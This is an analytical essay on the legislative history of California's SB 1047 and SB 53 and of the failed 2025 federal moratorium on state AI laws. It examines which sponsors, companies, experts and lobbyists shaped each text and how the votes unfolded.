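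The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill but did not sponsor it, may have influenced the audit requirement. In the spring it had asked for compulsory audits by outside firms certified by the new division, and the Senate committee had treated the idea favourably in its analysis. The Assembly committee then adopted almost the same requirement. But the bill already had a voluntary system for accrediting auditors, so the committee could have made audits compulsory without the institute's advice.

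Anthropic had more influence on the final version of the bill than any other company. It told Wiener in writing that it would support the bill if he made certain changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division. Wiener said he was "not wedded" to the division in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), released on 5 August. Ten days later he removed the division and gave its main duties to an existing agency.

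Anthropic had also objected that the attorney general could sue a developer for negligence before anything had gone wrong. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but a court could still order a developer to stop. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. False statements to the state would no longer count as perjury.

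Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting duties, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, later reported that Anthropic had "helped to redraft" the bill. The evidence that Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, shaped the final text is stronger than the evidence that Hendrycks did. Economic Security California lost its price rules even though it sponsored the bill.

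### The opposition

Wiener remembers about three months of near silence after he introduced the bill. Goldman reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024) that by July the opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and the researchers Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. In August eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk.

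Many critics thought the state should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating the models. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution podcast that the United States has no department of electricity, although people can do dangerous things with it. He feared that industries threatened by AI would use a central regulator to keep AI out. Wiener answered that a state can regulate both models and uses, and that the industry fighting his bill was also fighting bills on uses. Wiener's argument is stronger for weapons than for most other risks, because a terrorist who uses an AI model to make a virus is already breaking the law, and another law won't deter them.

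Open-source developers let anyone download and modify their models and can't recall them after release, so they feared liability for what strangers did with them. The August amendments made anyone who spent $10 million or more on modifying a covered model responsible for the result. They also excluded harm that the original model had not caused or materially enabled. Ball still expected the bill to discourage companies from releasing powerful open models. He was probably right about the few companies spending over $100 million on one, since they would have to show they had taken reasonable care before releasing it. Small start-ups had much less to fear, because the cost condition exempted their own models.

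Some opponents told developers that the bill could send them to prison, which Wiener called false. The claim was exaggerated, but until August the bill required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so a developer who knowingly lied might have faced criminal charges.

### The charge of self-interest

Ball saw the bill as the work of effective altruists, the movement that some RAND staff thought had too much influence on RAND's AI work. CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. He also noted that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills in 2021.

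The grants to CAIS matter because they helped build an organisation that was ready when Wiener sought advice. The housing grants are little evidence of influence on AI policy. Wiener was already a leading supporter of new housing, and a donor's support for his housing allies doesn't show that he took its instructions on another subject. The funder's agenda also can't explain the whole bill. Astral Codex Ten describes Economic Security California as an ordinary progressive group outside the AI safety movement, and by June the Service Employees International Union's state council was supporting the bill as well.

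Hendrycks had a more direct conflict of interest. In July 2024, Gray Swan, an AI safety company he had co-founded, launched publicly, and Gorrell argued that it could sell the tests developers would need to comply with the bill. Hendrycks replied that the company didn't plan to offer the required audits, which would check whether developers had followed their own protocols. Gorrell pointed out that developers might still buy Gray Swan's tools to prepare for an audit. Hendrycks then announced he would give up his stake. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave away about $20 million in shares.

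That response was costly, so greed was probably not why he supported the bill. As far as the record shows, he also wasn't responsible for the compulsory audits, which the Assembly committee added. But he should have dealt with his conflict of interest sooner. By the time he did, the bill was five months old and journalists had already found the conflict.

Opponents had financial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and it had backed Li's AI start-up, which was worth more than a billion dollars. After Google, Meta and OpenAI came out against the bill, it was hard to believe some critics' claim that the big AI companies wanted it to keep out competitors.

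### Votes, polls and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May. In late August the Assembly passed it 49–15 and the Senate approved the final version 29–9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*) and Astral Codex Ten. The bill lost Senate votes even though it had become weaker since May, so the campaign against it evidently had some effect.

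Both sides claimed public support. Opponents published a poll that, in Astral Codex Ten's mocking paraphrase, asked whether people supported a "horrible bill" that would "devastate innovation" with a "giant bureaucracy". The real wording was presumably less crude, but supporters complained that it argued against the bill before asking for an opinion. People from both sides then agreed on a neutral question, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Wiener later remembered support as "pushing 80%", but in the joint poll it was 71% even excluding people who gave no opinion.

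Kevin Frazier, a law professor who interviewed Wiener, compared such polls to asking people whether quasars will end the world, because few respondents know the answer but the idea sounds scary. The neutral wording addresses the complaint about bias, but not respondents' unfamiliarity with the subject. A governor could reasonably expect few voters to remember a veto on a subject they had barely thought about.

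Newsom's main stated reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument in April, telling the Senate committee that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, since smaller models could carry greater risks, though Sara Hooker and other critics of compute thresholds had also made similar points. Astral Codex Ten thought Newsom's reason insincere and wrote that nobody had opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models, which is not quite right given the coalition's objection.

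The argument has also held up better than the bill's supporters expected. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations that cost about $139 million in 2024 would cost about $72 million in 2026, below the bill's $100 million threshold. The state could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the cost threshold. The Assembly committee had foreseen this problem. Even if the bill missed some dangerous models, however, it would have covered others, and the veto left all of them without these rules.

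Supporters suspected that donors had mattered more. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, a technology investor who apparently lobbied against the bill. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and had organised other technology executives against the recall. This gives Newsom a possible motive but doesn't show what persuaded him. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its objections while there was still time to change the bill.

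### What survived

In 2025 Wiener introduced a successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed. It began with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and later added recommendations from a working group Newsom set up after the veto. The new law makes large developers publish their safety policies and report dangerous incidents, but doesn't require them to have a policy. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was "a liability law" and SB 53 is largely "a transparency law".

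Legal responsibility for catastrophes, the part the Center for AI Safety cared about most, was therefore gone. The sponsors can claim credit for keeping the subject on the agenda and for some of the provisions that came back. Ball can also claim some credit, because after the veto he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and named whistleblower protection and transparency as two of them. SB 53 roughly followed that approach, although Wiener could have chosen it simply because those were the parts Newsom was likely to sign.

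New York's RAISE Act also shows signs of SB 1047's influence. Wiener says that he works with legislators from New York. The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, an interview with the New York legislator Alex Bores, covers thresholds for "critical harm", the California bill's central term. The shared phrase suggests that later drafters borrowed SB 1047's language, even where they wanted different rules.

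### The three questions

Wiener would probably have introduced an AI safety bill in 2024 without the Center for AI Safety, because he had published an outline before he asked the center to be a sponsor. The bill might not have passed the legislature without its sponsors, who spent months lobbying and recruited allies, including more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. But Newsom vetoed the bill, so the sponsors' work did not change California law that year.

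The sponsors had a large effect on the bill as Wiener introduced it. Other advisers might have produced a less technical bill, or one closer to a copy of Biden's order. The sponsors' influence then shrank as the committees and Anthropic rewrote important parts. Ball and Wiener, who agree on little else, both describe a period in 2023 when few people outside the AI safety movement were paying attention to legislation, and the sponsors' advice counted most during that period.

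Without the sponsors, Wiener might have needed another year to produce a complete bill. The failed attempt in 2024 probably sped up SB 53, because by January 2025 he had a text to cut down and a coalition behind it, and the governor had publicly said that California should do something about AI risk.

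## California's expert report and SB 53

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Between the two decisions, experts he had appointed reported on how California should govern frontier models. Newsom commissioned the report, so it certainly reached him. It is less clear how much the report changed, because Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already written the stricter SB 1047.

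### The working group

In September 2024 Newsom asked three people for advice: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. They led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it hard for the bill's critics to argue that Newsom had turned only to its supporters.

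In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill and said they were not speaking for their institutions. Some of the people involved had worked at other think tanks or on earlier campaigns. Daniel Ho, a senior adviser, had co-written Stanford's white paper on a national research cloud. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Helen Toner of CSET reviewed the draft.

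The group published that draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 sets of comments. Academics, businesses and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter of them. Some commenters thought compute thresholds were necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but all agreed that the thresholds had serious flaws. The final version, published on 17 June, was more critical of relying on training compute alone. It also added recent evidence of danger, such as OpenAI's statement in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

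### Lessons from tobacco and oil

Governments risk guarding against dangers that never appear if they regulate AI early, and acting too late if they wait for proof. Bommasani and colleagues proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to publish test results and report accidents. They called this approach "trust but verify".

The report supported its argument with three historical cases. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and its security weaknesses persisted after it opened to the public. In 1988 a program written by a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but told the public the science was uncertain. Oil companies predicted global warming accurately and then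 publicly cast doubt on such predictions. The report concluded that early design choices are hard to undo, and that companies may hide what they know unless outsiders can check.

Some commenters objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models, so they are more cooperative than tobacco companies were. The authors agreed that the industries may have different motives. The cases have another weakness, which is that everyone already knew they had turned out badly. They therefore can't show how often a new technology needs early rules. (The report also describes seat belts, building codes and pesticide controls as successes, which has the same problem in reverse.)

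Recent evidence supports the case for disclosure even without the history. In a 2024 Stanford index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended more disclosure on both subjects, and on training data, security and pre-release testing. They wanted legal protection for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid safety testing. Under their proposal, developers would have to report serious incidents, users could report them voluntarily, and the list of reportable harms would be short at first. Whistleblower protections might cover contractors as well as employees, and reports of dangerous but legal conduct, such as a company ignoring its own safety policy.

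The authors thought thresholds based on how dangerous a model is or how widely people use it were promising, but acknowledged that neither method was ready. Compute could serve as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler had argued, provided that officials could later change the threshold or replace compute with another measure. The authors advised against general tests of company size because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model, and a size test might also cover a large company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

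### From January to September

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The first text was a placeholder on "frontier models" that changed no existing law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) shows that on 27 February he replaced the placeholder with two parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 that spring.

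On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener amended SB 53 to require safety plans, incident reports and a report on each new model. Eight days later he agreed to further amendments from the Assembly privacy committee, which had also rewritten much of SB 1047.

| Subject | Expert report, June | Bill before the report | Bill after the July amendments | Law signed in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
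| Safety plans | Developers disclose risks and safeguards | Absent | Large developers publish a plan and carry it out | Kept, with simpler disclosures |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Absent | Annual audits from 2030 | Audits removed |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Absent | Both, sent to the attorney general | Both, sent to the Office of Emergency Services, for fewer kinds of incident |
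| Models used inside the company | Oversight of internal use | Absent | Companies publish risk assessments | The state gets confidential summaries |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Protection for reporting "critical risks" | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks |
| Company size | Avoid general size tests | No revenue test | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
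| CalCompute | Outside its scope | Present | Present | Present, if the legislature funds it |

The report could therefore be the source of the safety plans, incident reports and audits, but not of CalCompute or the whistleblower protections, which were in the bill before the draft report came out. Some of the report's advice never entered the bill, including legal protection for outside researchers and disclosure of how people use the models.

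### Who decided what the law says

Nearly everyone involved credits the report with shaping SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), said that the bill included "many aspects" of the report. It also printed a letter from the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill with Encode and Economic Security California Action. The group wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53" and listed four recommendations that the bill carried out.

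The July bill matches the report so specifically that coincidence is unlikely. Its opening findings repeat sentences from the report almost unchanged. Findings impose no duties, but two operative passages also match closely. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for clarity about how much time and access outside testers get before a model's release, whether they are independent, and whether the developer limits what they can reveal. The July bill required developers to disclose all of this. It also told the attorney general to consider the report's three criteria when updating the definition of a large developer: how early a company can know whether it is covered, how easily it can work this out, and whether outsiders can check.

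But SB 53's main duties were older than the report. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols, audits and incident reports, and New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which also called for safety plans and incident reports. When the committee proposed audits in July, it cited the RAISE Act as well as the report. Wiener could have written most of the July version by turning the safety requirements in SB 1047, his vetoed bill, into duties to disclose. The sponsors also had a reason to exaggerate the report's role, since Newsom would find it awkward to veto a bill that followed his own experts' advice.

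The report's main effect may therefore have been to give Newsom grounds to sign SB 53. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) called it "groundbreaking" on the day it came out. In September, the office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as building on the report and included a joint statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who said that the law "moves us towards" the principles they had outlined. Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, was now publicly endorsing its successor.

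Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also suggest that he was not following the report's reasoning closely. He had complained that the earlier bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 has the same compute threshold and, against his experts' advice, a revenue test that excuses smaller companies from most of the duties. He had also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards regardless of how a model was used, but that is less of a problem for a law that mainly requires disclosure. He might have signed such a mild bill without any report.

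The bill became much milder in September. For a hearing on the 11th, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed 13 ways amendments had narrowed it since July "to address opposition concerns". The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to update who was covered. The Department of Technology would instead advise the legislature once a year. Developers still had to disclose how far outside testers were involved, but no longer what access they got, which removed one of the bill's closest matches with the report. The committee had written in July that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the report, but by September it had changed this to "some" recommendations.

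Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", which confirms that the governor's office took part in the negotiations. The committee did not record who asked for each cut.

The revenue test has a clearer origin. Anthropic had mentioned a $100 million threshold in a proposal on 7 July, and the committee cited that proposal when it adopted the figure nine days later. The committee justified the test by quoting the report's warning against relying on compute alone, but left out the report's warning about company size. The report partly supports the test, since it accepts that a revenue threshold may suit a law meant to spare start-ups.

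The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further, and they quoted the report's passage on company size in their letter. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The July version had allowed 30 days for a first minor violation, but the September version dropped that grace period.

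Most of SB 53 probably came from SB 1047. The report made it politically easier to bring those ideas back and added details of its own. The September negotiations then removed many of those details, along with the audits.

### Too weak, or the wrong government

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain in a plan how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it does not specify how safe a model must be. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own plan. This gives companies a reason to write vague plans, which are harder to break. Removing the audits also removed the best protection against vagueness, because the auditors would have had to report any plan too unclear to check.

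The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a plan. The amendments also excluded outside contractors who test or audit models, so the people best placed to notice a problem may lack protection.

Anthropic defended the bill in a letter to the committee. It said it already published a safety policy and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones, but that competition could tempt companies to "dial back" their programmes unless the law required them. This is a fair argument for making voluntary promises binding. It also means the law required little that these companies weren't already doing, which may be why Anthropic found it easy to support.

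Other critics think that states should not regulate frontier models at all. Developers sell the same model across the country, and differing state rules would multiply their paperwork. Anthropic wrote that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level", but supported SB 53 because it did not expect a federal law soon enough. The trade associations also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the confidential risk summaries from the Office of Emergency Services.

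Bommasani and colleagues wanted states to coordinate their rules, but pointed out that weak federal tobacco regulation had once overridden stronger state measures. SB 53 reduces overlapping rules in two ways. It stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict. The second provision would reduce duplication if Congress acted. It would not address the objection from people elsewhere that California's legislature is setting rules for products they use, which has some merit because so many leading developers are based in the state.

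### The law in operation

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but outsiders have limited information about its first year. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027, along with the Department of Technology's first advice on whom the law should cover. Published safety plans are also weak evidence of the law's effect, because the leading developers had such plans before it passed.

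The compute threshold could leave out some capable models. SB 53 requires a report on a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September that more efficient training may lower the compute needed to build a dangerous model. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

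The working group had warned against using compute alone and had asked for a way to change the metric. The July bill would have let the attorney general change it by regulation, with any new definition applying from 2027. Under the signed law, the legislature has to pass an amendment to change it.

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both descend partly from SB 1047, but the RAISE Act passed the legislature before most of SB 53's duties had been added to that bill. The version New York's legislators passed gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. California therefore probably influenced the final terms more than the decision to have a law. Illinois was also considering safety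 plans and audits before SB 53 required either, so a similar law there would not be good evidence of copying.

### The three questions

California would probably have passed some AI law in 2025 without the report, since the bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute had already cleared the Senate without a vote against it. It is less certain that the state would have passed a law on safety plans and incidents. Wiener left those subjects out until the governor's experts had finished, which suggests he doubted that provisions on them would pass without the experts' support. Something like the report was therefore probably necessary for the law Newsom signed that year. Other respected academics could have written it, but Li would have been hard to replace, because few opponents of SB 1047 had her standing.

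The report had a smaller effect on the law's content. Without it, Wiener would probably still have taken the main duties from SB 1047. The report's influence is most visible in the public's right to report incidents and in the July rules on outside testing, which the September amendments mostly removed. The revenue test stayed in the law despite the report's advice.

The working group may have delayed the safety provisions at first, because Wiener could have proposed them in January instead of July. Its report probably sped them up once it was out. If the report had taken three months longer, the legislature would have finished its work for the year, and a law on safety plans would probably have had to wait until 2026.

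## The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

Four months before Newsom signed SB 53, the US House of Representatives passed a provision that would have barred every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years, so California could not have enforced SB 53. A moratorium of this kind is a temporary form of preemption, the legal term for federal law overriding state law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a pause on AI regulation a year before the House vote, and journalists often name him as the source of the idea. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

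### A "learning period" for AI

The R Street Institute published Thierer's proposal on 29 May 2024, soon after Colorado adopted the first comprehensive state AI law and while California was debating SB 1047. He asked Congress to block new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and to preempt state and local rules that interfered with a national market. He didn't say how long the moratorium should last. Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property would still apply to AI, and states would keep some of their authority over fields such as education, insurance and law enforcement. The moratorium was meant to give small companies time to grow and policymakers time to find out which problems needed new rules.

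His main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped state and local governments from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on internet access and online commerce. It began as a three-year moratorium, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The act shows that Congress can restrict the states without regulating in their place, but it is less useful for deciding whether Congress should do so for AI. A state that can't tax internet access can raise the money from another tax, but it may have no other way to protect people from chatbots if it can't enforce a rule on them. Because the 1998 moratorium became permanent, opponents also had a reason to doubt that a pause on state AI laws would be temporary.

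Others soon made similar proposals. In June, Ball and Rozenshtein argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024) that states should leave it to Congress to regulate AI models themselves. In September, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, wrote in The Washington Times (2024) that Congress should copy the 1998 act. He said Congress could claim the sole right to regulate AI and then choose not to regulate it.

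### The patchwork argument

All these writers warned of a "patchwork" of state laws. In *1,000 AI Bills*, dated 9 May 2025, Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted almost eight new AI bills a day since January. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who interviewed Wiener about SB 1047, has posts at two libertarian think tanks, the Abundance Institute and the Cato Institute, according to the notes to a podcast by him and colleagues. He argued that Google or Microsoft could afford to follow fifty sets of rules but that small labs and university teams could not.

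The American Enterprise Institute, another market-oriented think tank, argued that a moratorium would put more pressure on Congress, because federal lawmakers could no longer point to state laws as a reason to avoid hard decisions. A moratorium could also have reduced that pressure, because companies that no longer had to worry about state laws would have had less reason to ask for a federal law.

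Counting bills overstates the patchwork of state laws, since most bills fail. By late June 2025, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted just over 75 AI measures that year, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). State laws that contradict each other are also hard to find. Obsolete's June 2025 investigation, *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, asked supporters of the moratorium for two laws that no company could obey at once. Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but no contradictory duties. Complying with different definitions still costs money, so the argument about small companies still holds.

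Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, made a better objection. Most state laws limit how people use AI, such as making fake videos of political candidates, and he compared these to speed limits, which regulate driving rather than car design. He added that if Congress wanted a learning period, it could learn more from fifty states trying different rules than from none. Chilson answered that general laws already cover most harms, and that states could rewrite the rest to apply to all similar products, whether or not they use AI.

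### The House text

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the moratorium on 11 May 2025 as part of the budget bill that President Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". The committee approved it 29–24, and the House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May. By then, the drafters had limited the moratorium to AI in interstate commerce and exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

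| | Thierer, May 2024 | House bill, May 2025 | Senate compromise, 29 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Temporary, with no fixed term | 10 years | 5 years |
| Who must pause | Federal agencies, states and cities | States and cities | States that take new broadband money, and their cities |
| What stops | New regulators, licences, open-ended liability and burdensome state rules | Enforcement of any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decisions | Much the same |
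| Exceptions | Some areas of traditional state authority | Criminal laws | Child safety and people's names, voices and images, unless the law is too burdensome |

Lichfield called the House text much broader than Thierer's proposal, which he thought covered only rules for developers. He was mostly right about the House text, which also froze laws already in force, but Thierer's proposal was never quite that narrow. Thierer had criticised Colorado's law, which also covers businesses that use AI, and in April 2025 he asked Congress to consider stopping similar laws elsewhere. The clearest difference is that Thierer wanted to restrain the federal government as well as the states, and the House left that out.

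### The budget rule and the broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 53. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but under the Byrd rule it can't include provisions that don't affect the budget, or whose effect on it is incidental to a policy aim. The parliamentarian, an official who advises the Senate on its rules, judges which provisions comply. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte had argued that the moratorium would "safeguard" $500 million the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The link between the moratorium and this spending was weak, since Commerce could have modernised its systems whatever the states did.

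Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version on 5 June that made the moratorium a condition of federal money for broadband. It later became a "temporary pause" for states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding. The Senate parliamentarian accepted the revised version on 21 June, which surprised senators and lobbyists.

Five days later she reopened the question. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, identified the likely reason, which was that the text as written could also have affected the existing broadband programme, worth about $42 billion. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Maria Cantwell, said the text would freeze the whole programme. Cruz's side then clarified that a state would risk its share of the older money only if it accepted some of the new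 money.

Even so, from a conservative point of view, the design would have restrained the wrong states. Obsolete calculated that Montana's broadband grant equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York, which was due to receive a similar amount. Rural Republican states would have found the money hard to refuse, while California could have turned it down and kept its AI laws. The Daily Signal complained that the measure would put rural broadband at risk without reining in California.

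The constitutional argument for the moratorium was that Congress can regulate commerce between states, and people everywhere use the same AI models. Opponents replied that states have a right to protect their residents, and Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, pointed out that many other industries already cope with different state rules. Past practice favored the opponents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area and usually divides the work with the states. When Congress does override state rules, it normally supplies its own, as it did for food labels in 1990. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 was an exception, but it was much narrower than the proposed moratorium.

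### Who put it in the bill

Thierer has a good claim to having proposed the moratorium first. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025), Lichfield and Obsolete all credited him with it. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium for AI* (2025), Thierer recommended it to a working group of Guthrie's committee on 3 April, five weeks before Guthrie released the text. He would have preferred comprehensive preemption, but he doubted that Congress could agree on a framework, so he proposed the moratorium instead.

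But he told an interviewer that he had written none of the bill's language, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. His denial is credible because he had every reason to claim credit. His April letter also quoted Guthrie and Obernolte criticising state regulation, so neither man needed R Street to persuade him that it was a problem.

The committee's members describe the provision as their own. Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) reported that Guthrie said Obernolte was instrumental in drafting it. Obernolte had co-chaired a House task force that in December 2024 suggested combining preemption with a strong federal standard. In February 2025 he told a conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing", but the bill he helped draft three months later proposed preemption without such a standard.

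Obernolte explained the change a year later, in Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He said the moratorium was "a messaging amendment" meant to start a conversation, and that he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it. He had a reason to play down a humiliating defeat, but his account fits the sweeping text and Guthrie's admission that the committee hadn't done enough to prepare other House Republicans. Obernolte did not say who had suggested a moratorium to him, which would have been the most useful testimony.

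Lobbying by technology companies is the strongest rival explanation. In their comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for some form of preemption. TechNet, a trade group, requested a moratorium on state laws about the development of frontier models until national standards existed. An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it but feared looking greedy. A consultant to the other side called it a coordinated effort by several companies. Both sources are anonymous, and a lobbyist for big companies might prefer to blame an investment firm. R Street was not entirely separate from the industry either, since Google and Amazon are among its funders.

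Cruz did not originate the moratorium, but it probably would not have reached the Senate floor without the broadband condition. Most likely, Thierer and a few others made it respectable to propose a pause without a federal standard, companies made preemption urgent, and Guthrie and Obernolte chose to combine the two in a budget bill.

### The coalition against it

On 16 May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject the moratorium. Legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors also opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Many of them had passed the laws it would have blocked. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said there were more than 200 such laws.

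The moratorium divided think tanks on the right. Conservative family groups saw it as a gift to companies that had already harmed children. The Institute for Family Studies' *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025) accused the party of returning to "old libertarian habits" after winning the votes of parents angry about smartphones and social media. The advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, the largest conservative think tank to take part, also opposed the moratorium.

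AI safety groups also opposed the moratorium, for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute lobbied senators through Jason Van Beek, a former aide to the Republican leader, John Thune. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, warned in Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) that the administration could use the new text to take back broadband grants. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", although most of his competitors favoured preemption.

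If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, four Republican votes would be needed. By 26 June Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had asked Thune to drop it, and two other Republicans had expressed concerns. Cruz therefore had good reason to negotiate with Blackburn.

### Two days in June

On 29 June the two senators agreed on a five-year pause with exceptions for state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of people's names, voices and images. The exceptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

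That evening Arnold and Bullock (2025) published an analysis arguing that the exceptions seemed not to cover the laws they were meant to protect, and that the condition would lead to a lot of litigation. A company that disliked a state's child-safety law could have argued in court that the law was too burdensome to qualify. In a letter, 130 organisations raised the same problem. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* reports that this letter seems to have changed Blackburn's mind, and that she left the deal when Cruz refused to remove the condition. On the night of 30 June she joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision.

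The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium greatly overstates the opposition to it. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against removal, was voting against all amendments on principle, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a LessWrong post. A day earlier, a weaker moratorium had a real chance of passing.

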